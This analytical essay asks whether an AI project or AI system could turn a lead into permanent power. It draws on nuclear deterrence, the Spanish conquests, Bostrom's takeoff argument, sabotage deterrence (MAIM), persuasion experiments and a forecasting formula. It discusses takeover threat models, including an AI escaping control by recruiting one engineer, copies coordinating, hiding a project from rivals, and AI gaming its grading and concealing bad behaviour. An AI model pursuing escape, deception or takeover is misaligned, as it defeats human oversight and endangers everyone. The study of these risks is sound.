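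### Why second-strike forces are hard to defeat

Nuclear weapons later became much harder to use for conquest because some countries built secure second-strike forces, meaning that enough of their weapons would survive any attack to let them retaliate. Missile submarines are the usual example, because they can hide at sea for months.

Suppose a country has ten such submarines on patrol, and an attacker has a 90% chance of sinking each one before it can fire. If the attempts are independent, the attacker has only a 35% chance of sinking all ten. Even if better planning raised the chance for each submarine to 99%, there would still be about a 10% chance that at least one survived, with enough missiles to destroy several cities.

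The attacker also has to trust an untested plan, and a government that misjudges a nuclear attack may not survive the mistake. The defender only has to keep some of its weapons out of reach, which doesn't require predicting the attack.

This protection would be much weaker if all ten submarines shared a flaw. A new sensor might reveal all of them at once, or an intruder might block the orders to fire. The attacker would then need one success instead of ten. A discovery that makes many separate defences fail together is a plausible way for AI to gain a decisive advantage. The defender's best protection is to keep different kinds of forces, such as submarines, aircraft and mobile missiles.

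### The Spanish conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and by August 1521 he had taken Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men. AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, also discusses Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who seized important ports around the Indian Ocean in the same period.

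Kokotajlo uses these cases to argue that a conqueror need not start with more power than everyone else combined, or grow much faster than they do. The Spaniards had steel, horses, guns and ocean-going ships, but this was before the Industrial Revolution, and their technical lead was small by later standards. Pizarro could also draw on Cortés's experience and copy his method of taking the emperor hostage, while Atahualpa had probably never heard of Cortés. If such small groups could take over large states, Kokotajlo argues, an AI system might do the same without first becoming stronger than the rest of the world.

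Kokotajlo warned that he was not a historian and had not studied the cases in detail. He says in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that he has since read some history books and that his overall opinion hasn't changed.

Historians tend to give the Spaniards less credit. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), emphasises disease and divisions among native peoples, along with steel weapons. Tens of thousands of native allies joined the siege of Tenochtitlan, outnumbering the Spaniards by perhaps fifty to one or more. Many came from Tlaxcala, a state that had long fought the Aztecs. Others had been Aztec subjects, and Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, treats their defection as part of a larger weakness in how the empire held power. The Spaniards' own accounts are unreliable on why they won, because the writers wanted to justify the conquest.

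The need for allies is consistent with Kokotajlo's argument, since winning over other people's armies is one way for a small group to gain power. An AI system could also try to exploit divisions among humans, but only if there are divisions to exploit. A few hundred Spaniards would probably have lost to a united Mexico.

Disease is a more serious difficulty. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox reached the city that autumn and killed the new emperor and a large part of the population. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor and his heir. Their deaths set off a civil war between two of the emperor's sons, which was just ending when Pizarro arrived.

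Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help Afonso in Asia. Afonso's victories there are good evidence that a small European force could win battles without an epidemic, but he mainly took ports that a fleet could supply and defend, and he conquered nothing like the Inca Empire.

Looking only at famous victories also makes conquest seem easier than it was. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four reached Mexico. In Chile, the Mapuche adapted to Spanish warfare. Lautaro, a young man who had worked with the Spaniards' horses, helped defeat and kill the Spanish governor in 1553. The Mapuche became skilled cavalry fighters and kept most of their territory for another three centuries.

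The Incas also adapted, but later in the conquest. In 1536 they besieged the Spaniards in Cuzco with a huge army and soon learned to use captured horses and weapons. By then the Spaniards had local allies and could bring in reinforcements by sea. Spain also had less to lose, because it could replace a lost expedition and the Incas had no way to attack Spain itself.

Spanish rule lasted about 300 years in both Mexico and Peru, so the early advantage became lasting power. But the leaders of the conquests kept little of it. The Spanish crown took the government of Mexico away from Cortés, and rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541.

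### Bostrom's comparison of two times

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether the first project to build an AI far more capable than people would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all opposition and keep control. He says this depends on how the project's lead time compares with the length of the takeoff, the time the AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

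He considers three speeds:

- **Fast, over minutes, hours or days.** The leading project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts.
- **Moderate, over months or years.** Either one project or several could go through the takeoff first.
- **Slow, over decades or longer.** Several projects will probably go through it at about the same time.

Bostrom finds that in past technology races, including those for the atomic and hydrogen bombs, the runner-up was typically a few months to a few years behind. If the leading project were six months ahead and its takeoff lasted two months, it would finish four months before its rival began its own. If the takeoff lasted five years, the rival would begin when the leader was a tenth of the way through.

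Today's leading AI laboratories appear to be only months ahead of their closest followers. On Bostrom's account, whether such a lead could become permanent power depends largely on whether the takeoff would be shorter than the lead.

He also considers why the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to take control of the world. Human leaders are often unwilling to risk what they already have, may be unsure whether a plan would work, and need the cooperation of people who may object. An AI that cared only about a distant goal might have fewer of these inhibitions, but it would still have to act through machines or people, and being more willing to take a risk doesn't make the risk smaller.

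A project can complete its takeoff first and still fail to gain lasting power. It also has to use its new abilities, and rivals may be able to stop it without matching them. A short lead becomes permanent only if

time to reach an outcome nobody can reverse < time for rivals to notice + time for them to stop it.

Suppose a project is nine months ahead of its rivals. It needs three months to develop a much more capable AI and four more to disable its rivals' computers for good. It succeeds if its rivals have to build an equally capable AI before they can respond. But if they notice after two months and can cut off the project's electricity a month later, the nine-month lead doesn't help.

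### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose relying on this kind of early response. They argue that if one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that if a state tries to build a superintelligent AI, its rivals have a reason to stop the project, perhaps with a cyberattack. The state could threaten its rivals' security if it keeps control of the AI, and the AI could threaten everyone if the state loses control. A state that expects its rivals to interfere may decide not to begin.

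The proposal doesn't require rivals to keep up in AI. A state that is two years behind may still be able to damage a data centre, which needs a lot of electricity, cooling and specialised hardware. The proposal might therefore work against a leader who would otherwise win before anyone caught up.

Mutually Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A country with a secure second-strike force can wait until after an attack to retaliate, but under MAIM, rivals have to act before a dangerous AI project succeeds, while they are still uncertain about what it can do. Longterm Wiki's *MAIM (Mutually Assured AI Malfunction)* lists critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the RAND Corporation and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Their concerns include how rivals would observe such a project, what activity would trigger sabotage,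 and whether sabotage could escalate into war.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that the threat of sabotage already exists and that governments should make it more stable. Governments could, for example, agree on which projects are unacceptable and allow some inspection of large data centres.

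That is a reasonable case for talking about the threat openly, but a state that wants to sabotage a project may be unable to do so in time. Suppose it has a 70% chance of detecting a dangerous project early enough and, if it does, a 70% chance of stopping it. The project then has a 51% chance of going ahead. A government that believed success would bring permanent control might accept those odds. It could also improve them by hiding the project or spreading it over many sites.

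Sabotage may also only delay the leader. During a four-month delay, for example, the leader can repair the damage and strengthen its defences, which will probably make a second attack harder. The delay matters most if rivals can use it to catch up or negotiate an agreement that both sides can check.

Errors in the other direction could be just as dangerous. A government that mistook an ordinary AI project for a bid for dominance might bomb a data centre and start the war it wanted to prevent. American analysts were wrong by years about when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb, even though building it required large factories and a supply of uranium. AI progress could be harder to judge, because a system might be improved without any new buildings.

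A state with secret access to a rival's computers would also face the Allies' problem with Enigma. If it used the access to disrupt a project, the rival could discover the intrusion and would then block it. Acting too early might waste the state's only opportunity on a project that was not yet dangerous, but if the state waited for better evidence, the rival might finish the project first.

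## What do these limits imply for forecasts about highly capable AI?

A government deciding whether to sabotage a rival's AI project needs a forecast of what the project could do. Such forecasts differ partly because people disagree about how capable AI will become. They also depend on assumptions about how quickly and how well everyone else will respond.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect people to stay in control of AI, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades because organisations take a long time to change how they work. They also argue that people already perform close to the limit of what is possible at some important tasks. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better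 than trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

On this view, institutions adapt slowly enough to delay AI's effects but quickly enough to contain its dangers. Both can be true, since a hospital might take three years to approve an AI system for diagnosis and still block a malicious email within an hour. But slowness can also weaken defence, as when organisations leave known software flaws unpatched.

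*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a LessWrong reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. Its author concedes that they are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but thinks the more important question is whether AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) correct the common misreading that "normal" means mundane or predictable.

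In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than AI's abilities do. For example, AI might design drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found a safe way to shorten them. They want institutions to reform, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's dangers.

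The position is easier to defend because none of the four theses in the restatement requires a ceiling on AI's abilities. However, delays such as regulatory approval protect people only where an AI needs their cooperation. A drug company needs approval to sell a medicine, but an AI doesn't need approval to break into a computer.

### The case for expecting a takeover

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people will have no chance to adapt. They think an AI far more capable than people would defeat them even though nobody can say how, just as a novice can expect to lose to a chess engine without knowing how it will win. Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures. If an AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to study what went wrong, and lessons from weaker systems might not apply to it.

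Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that the argument depends on a sudden jump in ability, which the book does little to defend. The philosopher William MacAskill objected similarly and added that an AI whose goals are slightly wrong won't necessarily cause a catastrophe. If progress is gradual, people can learn from the failures of AI systems that are almost powerful enough to be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that some system will still be the first that could win, and that its developers may not recognise it. This reply is a good reason to think gradual progress leaves some risk, but it doesn't show that disaster is nearly certain.

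In November 2026, Paul Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards AI systems for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. If he is right, people could lose one of their main ways of adapting, because developers who find bad behaviour and train against it might only teach the system to hide it. The warning is consistent with his strategy-stealing assumption, which he thought a failure of alignment could break.

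Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems might defeat humanity without being cleverer than people. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. If the copies worked together, they wouldn't need superior long-range planning, which Barak and Edelman doubt would help much.

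Speed would add to the advantage of numbers. An AI that works 50 times as fast as a person can do a year's work in about a week, possibly before a committee that meets monthly has its next meeting. But the AI can't make a factory's new machines arrive 50 times sooner, so speed helps most with plans that need only computers.

A hostile group running a million AI copies gains much less from its numbers if everyone else runs 50 million equally good ones that they can trust. Karnofsky's argument is therefore strongest if most AI systems have the same faults and would take the same side, which is possible if developers all train them in similar ways. Copies also share weaknesses. Like the AI traders that rushed to buy the same cryptocurrency, they may behave so alike that an opponent who can predict one can predict them all.

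### AI against expert persuaders

Forecasting and persuasion test the ceiling that Narayanan and Kapoor proposed. By mid-2026 the best AI forecasters had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters but not clearly passed them, so their prediction about forecasting still holds, though perhaps not for long. The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to the proposed ceiling.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in the UK how strongly they agreed with a political statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then exchanged text messages with a human or an AI who tried to change their mind, typically for about 14 minutes, and answered again. The researchers didn't tell people which kind of persuader they had. The table compares the changes with those among people who had chatted about a non-political subject:

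| Human persuaders | Number | Average change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. After the coaching, they used more facts but were not significantly more persuasive. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

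The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the persuaders, the number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims.

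The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say, not from finding arguments that people couldn't. People may well be close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be in 54 words. That doesn't help human persuaders much, since nobody running a real campaign would slow the AI's typing. The result fits Karnofsky's argument that speed and numbers can give AI a large advantage over people even without superior reasoning.

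In another experiment, canvassers from a company that had raised money for Save the Children competed with an AI to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. This shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say they believe. But it isn't a good test of whether AI can make people act against their own interests, because people may be glad to have given a few pence to children. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An AI's success at persuasion is only indirect evidence about how well it can manipulate people.

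The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's average effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A persuader who needs people to stay convinced would have to keep talking to them.

### From a conversation to a population

To persuade people outside a paid experiment, an AI first has to get them to have the conversation. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used an ordinary version for the same period and then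 had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

The secret arguments changed support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. They did have a small but detectable effect on a more sensitive measure that combined three questions. The single open conversation changed support by 21 points.

The secret version rarely had a chance to make its argument. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen basic income mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site for everyone. Even so, 40% of its users never saw the argument. Those who did typically saw 54 words about basic income in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open version. But low exposure wasn't the whole explanation, because users whose conversations offered the most openings saw the argument more than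 twice as often as those with the fewest and were no more persuaded.

Part of the gap between 1 and 21 points probably comes from timing. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, but measured the effect of the secret arguments weeks after many users had seen them. Even without this difference, a powerful method that reaches few people will have a small overall effect. If one user in 20 chose to have an open conversation and it moved support among them by 21 points, support among all users would change by about 1 point.

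A company could instruct its chatbot to argue more often, but users rated even this restrained version as more biased than the ordinary chatbot. They were less willing to keep using it, though they didn't use it any less during the experiment. A company that trained a model specifically for persuasion might do better. Velez and colleagues also point out that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

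Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, asks why there is no evidence of superhuman persuasion in the real world when every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to it. Tadepalli thinks the answer matters beyond politics because persuasion is one of the few tasks without a clear right answer where researchers can compare test results with real-world results. It may therefore indicate how well AI will do at other such tasks, including parts of AI research. Kapoor and colleagues likewise see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

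An AI trying to escape human control might need to convince only a single engineer, so mass opinion is a poor guide to this danger. Suppose each person it approaches has a 1% chance of helping and a 5% chance of reporting it, and otherwise does nothing. If it keeps approaching new people, it has a one in six chance of finding a helper before someone reports it. If good judgement about whom to approach raised the chance of help to 5%, it would have a one in two chance. We can learn little about which of these numbers is closer to the truth from the average effects of persuasion on thousands of strangers.

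### Do audiences become more resistant?

People resist AI persuasion more when they know what the AI is trying to do. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without any notice, and by 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI. The label made no real difference, and almost everyone had realised they were talking to an AI anyway. When the notice also revealed the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim, support rose by only 6.3 points.

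A general warning can work about as well. Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Before the conversation, they told some participants that an AI can be instructed to persuade them and may present only one side of an issue. This warning reduced the change in participants' opinions by about 48% without significantly reducing their trust in AI generally. Telling people which side the AI would argue for added no detectable protection.

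Warnings about bias can also make people resist accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT try to correct Americans' misconceptions about economics while staying truthful. Warning people that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. The people who were warned wrote more and argued back more, so they weren't just ignoring it. Politicians could use the same tactic against an AI whose answers were correct.

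These experiments show that people can resist when somebody warns them, but not that they become more resistant with experience. Nobody has followed the same audience through years of AI persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that warnings might lose their effect as people get used to them. Even with full disclosure, their chatbot moved opinion about as much as the professional canvassers did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, although the issues were different. A hostile AI would not reveal its instructions, so its targets would have to rely on general suspicion or a warning from someone else.

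### How accurate have AI forecasts been?

Most people have recently expected too little progress from AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when these leaders said something would happen in six months, a good guess would have been six to 18 months.

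Todd's own forecasts were also too low. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. By September the best score was 94%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July.

This is good evidence against assuming that progress is about to slow. The revenue figure also counts against the slowest forecasts of adoption, since customers don't usually pay for tools they can't use. But revenue comes from willing customers, so it is weak evidence of how AI would fare against people trying to stop it.

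A forecaster may underestimate an AI's abilities and still be right about its effects, or even overestimate them. Someone who expected AI only to match ordinary persuaders by 2026 would have been too cautious, since it beat champion debaters. But the same person would have been wrong in the other direction if they had predicted that a chatbot arguing secretly for eight weeks would change support for a policy by 5 points, which is too high. Besides the AI's abilities, the second forecast depends on how often people raise the subject, how much they read and whether they become suspicious.

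If AI progresses faster than expected, its effects can be worse because there is less time to prepare. Suppose a government expects AI to become able to attack its power grid in four years, and securing the grid takes three years. If the government starts now and the forecast is right, it will finish with a year to spare. If AI gains that ability in two years instead, the grid will be vulnerable for a year, even if the work stays on schedule.

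### A forecast in four parts

A forecast of whether an AI project will gain permanent power can keep these questions separate by using four estimates:

- **The initial edge, e.** The chance that the project would succeed if nobody interfered.
- **The response time, R.** The number of months before rivals notice and begin trying to stop it.
- **The time needed, T.** The number of months the project takes to reach an outcome that nobody can reverse.
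- **The chance of being stopped, s.** The chance, in each month after rivals begin to respond, that they stop the project for good.

If R is less than T, rivals have T − R months in which to act, so

chance of success = e × (1 − s)^(T − R).

If R is equal to or greater than T, the response comes too late and the chance is simply e.

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any real project. Suppose the project has a 60% chance of succeeding if nobody interferes and, once rivals respond, they have a 20% chance of stopping it each month. The table gives its overall chance of success for two values of T:

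| Rivals' response time | Project needs 12 months | Project needs 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 4% | 16% |
| 3 months | 8% | 31% |
| 6 months | 16% | 60% |
| 9 months | 31% | 60% |
| 12 months or more | 60% | 60% |

For a project that needs a year, cutting rivals' response time from nine months to three reduces the chance of success from 31% to 8%. If rivals respond after three months, raising the initial edge, e, from 60% to 90% increases that chance only to 12%. But if greater ability also lets the project finish in six months, the chance rises to 46%. An AI's advantage in one contest may therefore matter less than how much time it saves.

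People who disagree about AI would choose very different numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize that institutions change slowly, which implies a large T wherever a plan depends on those institutions, and the resilience they recommend would raise s. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a hostile AI to hide until people can no longer stop it, which means R exceeds T. Christiano's worry about systems that game their grading also implies a large R, while the fast-working AI copies Karnofsky describes would reduce T. Todd's results are a reason to raise e, or to expect such a project sooner, but they are not direct evidence about R or s.

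Forecasters can't safely put an average response time into the formula. If rivals are equally likely to notice after three months or after 12, a project that needs a year has about a 34% chance of success, which is the average of 8% in the first case and 60% in the second. Using the average response time of 7.5 months would give only 22%. The formula is therefore likely to understate the danger if a forecaster ignores the possibility that nobody will notice in time.

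The four estimates may also depend on each other. An AI that plans better may also hide better, which increases R, and may prepare backups that make s smaller. But a project that rushes to reduce T may have to use so much electricity or break into so many computers that rivals notice sooner.

Finally, the formula covers a single attempt. If each attempt had an 8% chance of success, ten independent attempts would have a 57% chance of at least one success. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because people would probably respond faster after a failed one. If the first failure cut the response time from three months to zero for all later attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten would fall to about 37%.
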